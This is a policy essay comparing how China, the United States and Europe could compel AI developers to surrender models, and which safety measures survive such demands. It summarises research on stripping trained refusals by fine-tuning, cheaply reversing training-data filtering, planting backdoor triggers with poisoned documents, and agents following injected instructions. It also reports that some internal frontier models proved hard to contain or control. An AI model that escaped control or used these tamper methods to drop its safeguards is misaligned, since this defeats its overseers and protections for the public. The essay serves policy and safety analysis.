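Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, kept its terms and obtained a court order within 17 days of suing. No similar case is on record in China. The refusal was still expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the government's measures against it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US drug regulator. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

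The government did all this without seizing anything. It used its buying power as a very large customer and its influence over thousands of companies that also wanted its business. The threat of a Defense Production Act order may have affected other developers too, even though no order followed. Baker, in a passage Rozenshtein quotes, writes that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." A Chinese official who reminds a founder about permits is using much the same method, though courts constrain the official less.

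The department also had alternatives. Rozenshtein reported in February that other leading developers had accepted its terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. Anthropic's refusal therefore protected its own rules but did little to restrict the military. Anthropic's best bargaining asset turned out to be its next model, Mythos, which had strong cyber abilities. In April, while government lawyers were defending the blacklisting in court, the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

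The case barely addressed whether the government can compel a developer to hand over model weights, because Claude was already running on military systems and the dispute was over how the department could use it. A developer that refused to supply a model at all would rely on the untested parts of the Defense Production Act.

### Europe's powers of access

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model. To do so it may request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That list doesn't mention weights. The Commission could argue that some tests require them, and a developer could answer that supervised tests on its own servers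 would be enough. If the model is unsafe or breaks the rules, the Commission can restrict it or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers resemble those of China's internet regulator more than those of the PLA. The Commission cannot requisition servers, its officials must protect trade secrets, and the Act leaves military uses to the member states. Some member states have strong powers of their own. France revised its defence code in 2023 so that the cabinet can requisition people, goods and services to meet a present or foreseeable threat to essential national activities. That would give a French developer such as Mistral more reason to worry about the French government than about the Commission.

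Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows the government to issue technical capability notices, which require communications companies to maintain the means to carry out warrants. This can include removing encryption. The press revealed in early 2025 that Apple had received a notice covering encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users. These notices are aimed at users' data, so they are a poor tool for obtaining model weights.

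A national security notice can go further and require a company to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. This is the closest power in these Western laws to article 14 of China's intelligence law. A chatbot provider might fall within the Act's broad definition of a telecommunications operator, and could then have to run its model for an agency. A senior judge must approve both kinds of notice, and the company must keep them secret. There is no public case of a minister using either kind to obtain a model.

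### Different in kind or in degree?

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mobilisation, or an intelligence task or security case in peacetime | A presidential decision that an order serves national defence; warrants, directives or letters for user data | Checking compliance, or a suspected serious risk from a model |
| Scope | Servers and staff after mobilisation; data in peacetime cases; weights arguable | Compute, and information about models; weights untested | Documents and access for testing; no power over compute |
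| Secrecy | Duty to keep intelligence work secret | Gag orders on surveillance demands; none built into the Defense Production Act | Officials must protect trade secrets; the company may speak |
| Court review | Limited, mostly after the event, and barred for acts of state | Can block an order before it takes effect, with deference on national security | EU courts can annul decisions and change fines |
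| Compensation | Fair and reasonable, but for direct losses in the April draft | Payment for orders; market value for property taken | None for an inspection |
| Public objection | Legally risky, with no known case of an AI developer objecting to the PLA | Constitutionally protected; courts disagree over whether Anthropic suffered for it | Protected |

Those who think the Chinese and Western systems are fundamentally different point to the lower half of the table. Tanner and Clarke both stressed how little restrains the Chinese state, and Lin's judgment is strong evidence for the contrast. Lin read the government's internal emails, published them and told the defense secretary that he had broken the law. Truman returned the steel mills within hours of losing in the Supreme Court, even though the country was at war.

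The argument that American and Chinese powers differ only in degree rests on the statutes and on how officials use them. The Defense Production Act applies in peacetime and defines materials more broadly than the Chinese draft, and managers who violate it can go to prison. Surveillance orders are secret in both countries. The D.C. Circuit held that balancing the risks of new technology is up to the president and the defense secretary, a position a Chinese court would readily accept. Officials in both Washington and Beijing also found that they could put pressure on a company through its customers without ordering it to hand anything over.

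The second view is mostly right about the wording of the laws. Someone comparing only the clauses on compulsory supply might well find the American one more frightening. But copied weights can't be recalled, so the time between the demand and the transfer matters more than the wording. An American developer can use that time to publish the demand, unless it is classified, and to ask a judge to stop it, whereas a Chinese developer can ask to see the officer's papers. That is a difference in kind, though it would probably shrink in wartime. The D.C. Circuit cited an active military conflict when it declined to suspend a blacklisting, and judges would be even more reluctant to block an order for a model that commanders said they needed in the fighting.

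## Which safety arrangements inside a developer survive a state demand?

Once a state has a copy of a model's weights and people who know how to train models, no safety arrangement inside the developer is reliable. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives the longest-lasting protection, because the protection is part of the model, but undoing it can cost less than $100 in computing time. Most other arrangements work only while the developer controls the servers. They can still slow a demand or make it harder to hide, which helps if a court, a legislature or the public can act in the meantime.

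The law behind a demand mostly determines whether a developer can disclose it. China's intelligence law imposes secrecy, while the US Defense Production Act leaves a company free to publish an order unless the government classifies it.

| Arrangement | Can the state lawfully override it? | Could the developer disclose that? | Does it protect a copied model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | China: yes, by ordering staff to open the file. US: untested | China: not if the request concerns intelligence work. US: yes, unless classified | No |
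| Usage terms | China: yes, with any power that covers the model. US: arguably, for a model already on sale | China: risky. US: yes, unless classified | No |
| Trained refusals | China: yes after mobilisation, doubtful before. US: doubtful | China: unlikely. US: yes, unless classified | Very little |
| Removal of dangerous training data | China: yes after mobilisation, doubtful before. US: doubtful | China: unlikely. US: yes, unless classified | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
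| Withheld release | China: yes. US: untested | China: unlikely. US: yes, unless classified | No |
| Outside evaluation and incident reporting | Yes, by keeping later work secret | Results already published stay public | No |
| Boards and whistleblowers | They can't veto a valid order | China: complaints to the authorities only. US: some protected channels | No |
| A pause in training | China: yes after mobilisation. US: untested | The end of a public pause is hard to hide | No |
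| Deletion of the weights | Not once the file has gone | Yes, if it happened before any demand | No copy exists |

### Weight security and usage terms

A lawful demand gets past encryption and access rules because the company's own staff open the file.

A rule that two people must approve each access to a model's weights still has some value, because Chinese officials could approach a company's staff one by one, as Tanner warned. An engineer who received a private request couldn't copy the weights alone, and the log would record any attempt. The official would probably have to go to the company's managers, who could at least ask which law the request relied on.

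A developer could go further and split the decryption key among staff in several countries, so that no single government could force enough of them to decrypt the model. This would be awkward to run, and it may not protect a model in use, because the servers have to decrypt it before it can answer anyone, and whoever controls the servers may be able to read it there. An American court could also punish a company for failing to produce a file it controlled, even if part of the key was held abroad. A Chinese developer might need a licence to keep a restricted model abroad.

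Usage terms don't bind a government that takes a model without buying it, and a government that is already a customer can try to change them. In Rozenshtein's account of a dispute under the US Defense Production Act, officials would argue that Claude without Anthropic's limits is the same product on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version without them. US Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise.

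Still, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms in a contract, so it had to ask the company to drop them, which gave Anthropic a specific request to refuse in public.

### How long trained refusals last

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as planning a cyberattack. Anyone who has the weights can remove these refusals by training the model further. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For every model, at least one form of tampering made it comply with harmful requests and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth.

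Further training can also remove refusals by accident. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training on 400 conversations undid newly added safety training, even when all the conversations were harmless. A military unit could therefore weaken a model's safeguards just by teaching it the unit's jargon.

These models are much smaller than the ones a state would most want, so the amount of work may differ. But a government laboratory with its own copy can try as often as it likes without the developer seeing. Refusals are more useful when officials use the model through the developer's servers, for example with a regulator's test account, because the developer can then watch for attempts to get around them.

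Armed forces also have a reason to want a model's refusals removed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. An American developer would have decent arguments against an order to retrain its own model, although Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. If officials already had the weights, their own contractors could retrain the model without such an order.

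### Removing dangerous training data

Dangerous knowledge is harder to elicit from a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, over ten times as many as models given safeguards only after the main training.

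Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter with those 10,000 steps would cost less than $100 in computing time, if suitable texts were available. In their experiments, on models that learn patterns in proteins, they removed viral proteins from the training data and then restored the lost abilities for about $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so a frontier model would be more expensive, though the sum would still be trivial for a defence ministry.

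Researchers are finding stronger methods. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical knowledge and also suppressed it during training. Restoring a one-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. But if a factor of 20 also applied to the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker would still spend no more than $2,000 to restore the filtered knowledge.

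O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data rather than computing time. The dataset they used contains fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, yet it and its companion datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. A dataset of dangerous knowledge could be much harder to assemble. That would seriously hinder a small terrorist group, but a state with a weapons laboratory or a hacking agency already employs the experts and owns the documents.

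A state might not need to retrain the model, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question. Filtering also seems to work poorly on general tendencies that don't depend on particular facts, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. And it can't cleanly remove dangerous skills that overlap with useful ones, as Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests.

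According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a developer could fairly efficiently train a model on the material it had filtered out of the training data, although this would be expensive for an outsider. The paper suggests offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. This is sensible for ordinary customers, but a state agency would ask for the complete model. Filtering gives some protection against a state only if the developer has no unfiltered version on its servers.

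### Holding back, pausing and deleting

A developer that decides not to release a model still has the model file, which a state could demand. An American company could cite that decision as an argument against supplying the army, although the argument is untested. The same decision gives a Chinese company no argument for refusing.

Pausing training prevents the next model from existing but doesn't protect the current one. A state with enough compute could take a half-trained model and continue training it. After mobilisation, Chinese officials could also put the engineers back to work. An American order to resume a training run would raise the same untested questions as an order to retrain a model without its refusals.

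Deleting the weights puts them beyond any demand, but only if the company does it in time. In the United States it is a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, and a Chinese company that wiped a file after officers had asked for it would risk prosecution for obstructing them. The company would also still have the data, code and staff, so a state could order or pay it to train the model again, with a delay of perhaps several months.

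Few developers would want to destroy model weights, because they are so valuable. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy did promise to delete the weights of a model that the company couldn't adequately secure. But in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It did so for reasons unrelated to governments, such as future research, but a government can still demand the archived models.

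### Evaluators, boards and whistleblowers

An outside evaluator can't stop a government from taking a model. But if the evaluator has already published what the model can do, other governments and the public will know what the state has acquired. The drawback of early publication is that it also reveals who has a powerful model. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, intelligence services around the world learned which company had such a model.

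After a transfer, outsiders learn only what the state chooses to share. An army that runs a copy of the model on a closed network doesn't have to tell the developer when something goes wrong. California's incident-reporting rules apply to the developer, which may not know about the incident.

Some evaluators work for the state. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). National security agencies could get this early access, but companies can decline, and the government can't use the review to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House settled the details in August but still hadn't published them by September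 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the agencies may keep after a test or whom they may share it with.

A company's board can comply quietly with a state demand, negotiate or pay for a lawsuit, but it can't release the company from a valid order. An independent board matters most when refusal is lawful but expensive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, makes it harder for investors to replace an executive who turns down a government contract on safety grounds, but it doesn't protect that executive from the government.

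Whistleblowers can reveal a demand that managers have accepted. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. If the demand is classified, an employee could go to prison for telling a newspaper, but could take some complaints to inspectors general or the intelligence committees of Congress. A Chinese engineer could complain to a higher office of the same state, but would risk punishment for telling anyone else.

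### One dangerous model and three demands

Suppose the Nanjing developer and an otherwise identical company in Texas each train a new model. In tests, each model finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems and writes working attacks without human help, which puts it past its company's threshold for dangerous capabilities. Both companies decide not to release their models. They also require two people to approve any access to the weights, and have trained the models to refuse requests for attacks.

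A regulator hears about the model and asks to inspect it. In Nanjing, the internet regulator has no clear right to see a model that the company uses only internally. But the company is waiting for the same regulator to accept its next public chatbot, so it lets officials test the model on the company's servers. In Texas, a federal agency asks for 30 days of access under the June order. The company could decline but agrees, partly because it hopes to sell to the government. In both cases, officials see how the model behaves, the weights stay where they are, and the company doesn't have to release anything.

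A month later, state security officers in Nanjing ask for the model's weights. They say they need the model for intelligence work on foreign networks, and they cite the duty to give "necessary" support. The company asks to see a written approval and offers to run the model for them under supervision. If the officers accept, the company keeps its weights but helps them break into foreign systems, which it had trained the model to refuse to do. If they insist on a copy, no court will rule in time, and the managers could face prosecution for obstruction. Two engineers approve the access, as the company's rules require. The company can't tell its customers, investors or any foreign safety institute.

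In Texas, an intelligence agency makes the same request. No surveillance law covers the request, so the company refuses. The government could issue an order under the Defense Production Act, and the company could publish the order and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials could also threaten the company's other federal contracts. The most likely result is a deal in which the agency uses the model on agreed terms, much as the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos. The company would still be withholding the model from everyone except one powerful customer. It would have had a chance to negotiate the safeguards, and the weights might never leave its control.

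Then a war starts, and the army needs the cluster. The Nanjing city government requisitions the machines and assigns the engineers to defence service. If state security has shared its copy of the model with military intelligence, the army now also has the compute to run it at scale. If it hasn't, the weights are still on the disks, and the army can order the engineers to open them. An engineer who wiped the disks at that point would be disobeying orders in wartime.

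If the president allocates a cluster in Texas to the Defense Department, the company probably has to give it up. But an order for computing capacity doesn't cover the files on the machines. The company can move the weights elsewhere and clear the disks before the handover, as a cloud provider would between customers. To get the model as well, the government has to issue another order, which the company can challenge separately, though a judge might well side with the government during a war.

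The outcomes for the two companies start to differ when the security agency makes its request. Both have the same internal rules, but only the Texas company can refuse and be heard. By the end, the Nanjing model may be running on a military network with its refusals removed. The Texas company has lost its cluster and may also lose its model, but the public will know about both orders unless the government classifies them.

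### Publishing the weights

If a developer has already published a model's weights, the state doesn't need to compel it to hand them over. A developer could even publish a model deliberately to deny its government an exclusive advantage. That would be a terrible way to protect a model that can carry out cyberattacks, because anyone could then use it to attack. It might make sense for a less dangerous model, but a state has less reason to seize one.

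A company that publishes its models still has other things the state could want. Officials can't download the model it is still training, and they need chips to run any model, data to adapt it and engineers who know its quirks. Publishing every finished model therefore makes the company's unfinished models, cluster and staff relatively more attractive targets. Removing safeguards takes few resources, which adds to this appeal, because a small team of capable engineers can turn a free model into one suited to military work.

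Chinese developers may lose the freedom to make this choice alone. On 22 October, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for overseas use, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said that companies could keep selling their products as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

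Registration looks like light supervision so far, but it lets officials see which models are about to become public, and they could later use it to hold back the best ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials' July talks with AI companies about export limits also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Both measures could leave the PLA with fewer frontier models to download.

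### Keeping a model inside the company

Some people at American developers want to keep their strongest models out of public use. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

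Internal use does remove some dangers. Criminals can't use a model they can't access, and competitors can't train their own models on its answers. The companies could still share some of the benefits through narrower products for business or science.

But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. The company also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Keeping a model internal doesn't protect it from a state demand either, because the model file exists and the staff can run it.

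Internal-only models could also make a secret transfer harder to notice. Thousands of outsiders test a public model every day and can check the developer's claims against its behaviour, but only the company's staff know an internal model that well. If a government obtained an internal model, it would be the only user outside the company, and few people could recognise the model's output or judge how dangerous the model was.

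A state that obtained a model's weights would also have to control the model. If the people who built it struggle to contain it, a military unit with less experience and without the developer's monitoring tools will probably do worse. This risk is a good argument for the proposal to stop training such models, since a government can't take a model that nobody has made. A developer could also raise the risk with its own government, which has no interest in running a system it can't control.

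### When the state orders safety

A government that can force a developer to hand over a model can also force it to test the model, take it off the market or stop training. Someone who worries mainly about reckless companies could reasonably welcome that power. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause partly because its competitors might not pause too. A government can stop every developer in its territory on the same day, which removes that excuse. Chinese authorities could probably do this within hours, and courts would be unlikely to stop them.

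Such an order can work fast, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, citing national security. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the directive on 12 June and said it would switch the models off for all users. The Commerce Department soon lifted the restrictions, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then Anthropic had worked with regulators on its safety systems and added a classifier that blocks attempts to exploit software, according to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala).

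State pressure therefore gave two powerful models stronger safeguards in less than three weeks. No usage policy or board resolution has a comparable record. Still, the directive covered who could use the models, and it didn't require the government to show that they were safe for anyone else. The White House also pushed for limits on OpenAI's latest models, and *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes swift opposition to the abrupt change of policy. The recall worked because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Neither Washington nor Beijing could have recalled a model whose weights were already on thousands of other people's machines.

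The effect of an order to make a model safer also depends on what officials mean by safe. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, argues that the main methods for making models safe can also serve censorship. Filtering training data can remove instructions for making a virus, but it can also remove an account of a massacre. Filtering public datasets could also affect the models of other developers who use them without knowing about the changes. These risks aren't a reason to give up on filtering, but it's hard to judge a government's enthusiasm for AI safety rules without checking which topics it forbids. China's current tests for public chatbots are mostly about content.

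State power is most useful for safety when the danger comes from somebody other than the state. Governments have good reasons to keep attack tools away from criminals and foreign rivals, and they can enforce a ban better than any company. They have much weaker reasons to restrict their own armed forces. The same government can order a developer to halt and also demand its weights. Beijing could forbid the Nanjing company to release or run its model while the PLA went on using its own copy. The ban would protect the public from amateur hackers, but the developer could not check what the army's copy was doing.

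## Can agreements across borders rely on what a Chinese developer promises?

A foreign partner can rely on a Chinese developer's promise only if it can check the result itself. A customer that runs downloaded weights on its own servers can make sure its data stay there, whatever Chinese law requires of the developer. But a foreign government or laboratory can't verify that the developer hasn't given a model to the Chinese state. An agreement that depended on the developer not doing so would need the Chinese government as a party, and even then inspectors would find it far harder to detect one copied file than to monitor large training runs.

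### Hosted services and downloaded weights

DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to the company's servers, which need the readable text to answer them. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it keeps users' data in China, where the police and intelligence agencies can demand that data, possibly in secret. A confidentiality clause gives customers little protection, because a contract can't override a legal duty and customers would probably never learn of a breach.

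In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek's app and website a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the committee's claims "groundless", according to The Washington Times (2025). That June, an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Chinese surveillance agencies, but gave no public evidence. South Korea's privacy regulator made a more ordinary finding, that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a ByteDance cloud company without users' consent. Some Chinese developers also serve their models from Singapore or elsewhere, but this protects users' data only if staff in China can't access the logs.

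Downloaded weights work differently. They are a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. If a customer runs the model on its own machines, the questions and answers stay there, and the developer may not know the customer exists. A cautious customer can disconnect the server from the internet and confirm that no data leaves.

The remaining risks mostly come from what the developer did before release. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, stresses that the makers of open-weight models are still subject to the National Intelligence Law. The law doesn't help Chinese officials read conversations on a server in the United States, but in theory an agency could ask a developer to train a hidden behaviour into the next version of its model. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute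 showed in October 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A developer could do much more because it controls the whole training process.

Customers would struggle to find such a trigger. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously flawed code 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, and 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Few buyers would have thought to mention Tibet in a coding test. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably a side effect of the model's political training rather than sabotage.

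The danger grows when a customer uses the model as an agent with access to email and the web, because it can then send data out. US government testers found in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. DeepSeek has released newer models since, so a customer would need to repeat the test.

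### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China. They had spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their main cases were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

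Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees accept that using American servers makes it much less likely that customers' data will go directly to China.

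It is hard to tell how many other companies do the same. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent a year later. His figures closely resemble those of OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to many models. But the Chinese share there reached nearly 30 per cent only in some weeks, and such data leave out companies that host their own copies.

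The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. The comparison is reasonable for the cost of replacement, and the chairmen add that a renamed or adapted model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. The comparison works less well for the supplier's control, because a supplier of network equipment keeps servicing and updating it, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until the customer changes it.

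Their most alarming evidence is about attackers. They cite break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and note that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. This is a serious argument against releasing the weights of such models. But attackers could still download them even if every American company stopped using Chinese models.

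The recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, sharing information about threats, penalising developers that copy American models' capabilities, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Most of these measures would work without cooperation from Chinese developers, which is sensible if the aim is to protect American customers, but they would do less to limit what a developer's own government does with the model.

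None of the three companies immediately replied to Smalley's request for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on parts of the report, found no allegation that they had broken a law. Earlier, in August, industry experts told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), that politics was driving the inquiry and that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about the costs, since the chairmen say that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

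### A pledge between two companies

Suppose the Nanjing developer from the earlier examples and its counterpart in Texas agree not to release any model that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Each also promises to warn the other if anyone outside its own company obtains the weights. A year later, state security takes a copy of the Nanjing model for intelligence work and reminds the managers of their duty of secrecy. The Nanjing company has kept its promise not to release the model, but it can't warn the Texas company without breaking Chinese law.

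When it signs, the Texas company can foresee that silence from the Nanjing company would mean either that nothing had happened or that the Nanjing company couldn't talk about it. The two companies could agree on a "warrant canary", a regular statement that no secret demand has arrived, which a company stops making once one does. But Chinese officials could treat the missing statement as a leak, or tell the Nanjing company to keep issuing it. The Nanjing company has similar doubts about the Texas company, because an American company can't tell a foreign partner about a classified demand.

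Neither company can promise what its government will do, so the governments would have to make that promise themselves. They could agree not to take models that the pledge covers, or to declare any they do take. They would also have to release company staff from secrecy so that they can answer inspectors' questions. The same limits would have to apply to the governments' own military laboratories, because otherwise a state could close its companies' dangerous projects and continue them there.

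In China, it also matters who signs. A ministry under the State Council has no authority over the PLA, so a commerce minister's commitment couldn't cover the military. Xi's personal commitment could cover both the military and the civilian government, because he chairs the Central Military Commission and leads the Party.

### What inspectors could see

Large training runs are the easiest thing to verify, because they need a lot of hardware for a long time. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40 per cent of that. With 10,000 of them, the Nanjing developer could reach 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President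 Biden's 2023 order, would then take about 290 days, or 29 days on a cluster ten times as large.

Electricity use gives a second estimate. Each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so 100,000 chips use about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the substations and cooling equipment for a site of that size. The Nanjing cluster would use 14 megawatts and could look like an ordinary data centre. Power readings also can't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

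Inspectors would therefore want to count the chips and check their serial numbers against sales records. Smuggling makes those records unreliable. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought tens of thousands to several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. American export controls make an honest count less likely, because an operator with banned chips has a good reason not to declare them. Counting chips made in China would also require inspectors at Chinese factories.

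Inspectors could check what the chips are doing with a method that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer regularly records a digital fingerprint of the partly trained model, along with the data and settings for each stage. Inspectors later choose a few stages at random and rerun them on machines they trust. If the results don't match the fingerprints, the developer has lied about the run. The developer can keep its model secret if the rerun takes place in a sealed facility that both governments have examined.

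*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check on computing that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat all six. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a determined opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology. Inspections would need less engineering but more political trust, which the two governments have little of.

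None of these methods would reveal a copied file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. The Nanjing company could send it over a fast connection in under 15 minutes, or an officer could carry it out on a portable drive. To run it, the army would need perhaps 16 chips and a little over 20 kilowatts, too small an operation for any satellite to pick out. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would put every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips under monitoring. Even that very intrusive limit would barely cover the machines needed to run one copy.

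| Promise | What outsiders could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Chips, electricity and fingerprints of the run | Undeclared chips, or work spread over small sites |
| Safety tests before release | The same tests, repeated on supervised machines | A more capable version that the developer doesn't submit |
| No public release of a dangerous model | Whether the weights or a service appear online | Private or military use |
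| No transfer of weights to the armed forces | Heavy use at sites open to inspection | The copy itself, and use on a few servers |

The most useful agreements would therefore limit training, before there is a model for either army to take. An agreement to restrict finished models has to rely on each government's promises about its own armed forces.

### The US-China talks

China and the United States are talking about AI, but they haven't announced any way to verify each other's conduct. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, the Chinese commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi and Trump agreed later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting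 AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. According to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would help with the second promise in the table, because governments can't compare test results until they know how the other side tests. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that public statements didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

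Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in launching any major military operation. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. The difference may only reflect diplomatic caution, but it leaves no shared public wording that either side could hold the other to.

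Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. The pledge would be very hard to verify, because an inspector could see that a command system had a button for a human to press, but not whether an officer in a crisis would stop to think before pressing it. The pledge also doesn't restrict which models an army may acquire or how it gets them.

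The governments also disagree about the proper forum. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI but was still willing to talk to Washington, Xinhua reported. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their disagreement makes an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy unlikely for now. Two states can still inspect each other without one, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles from 1988.

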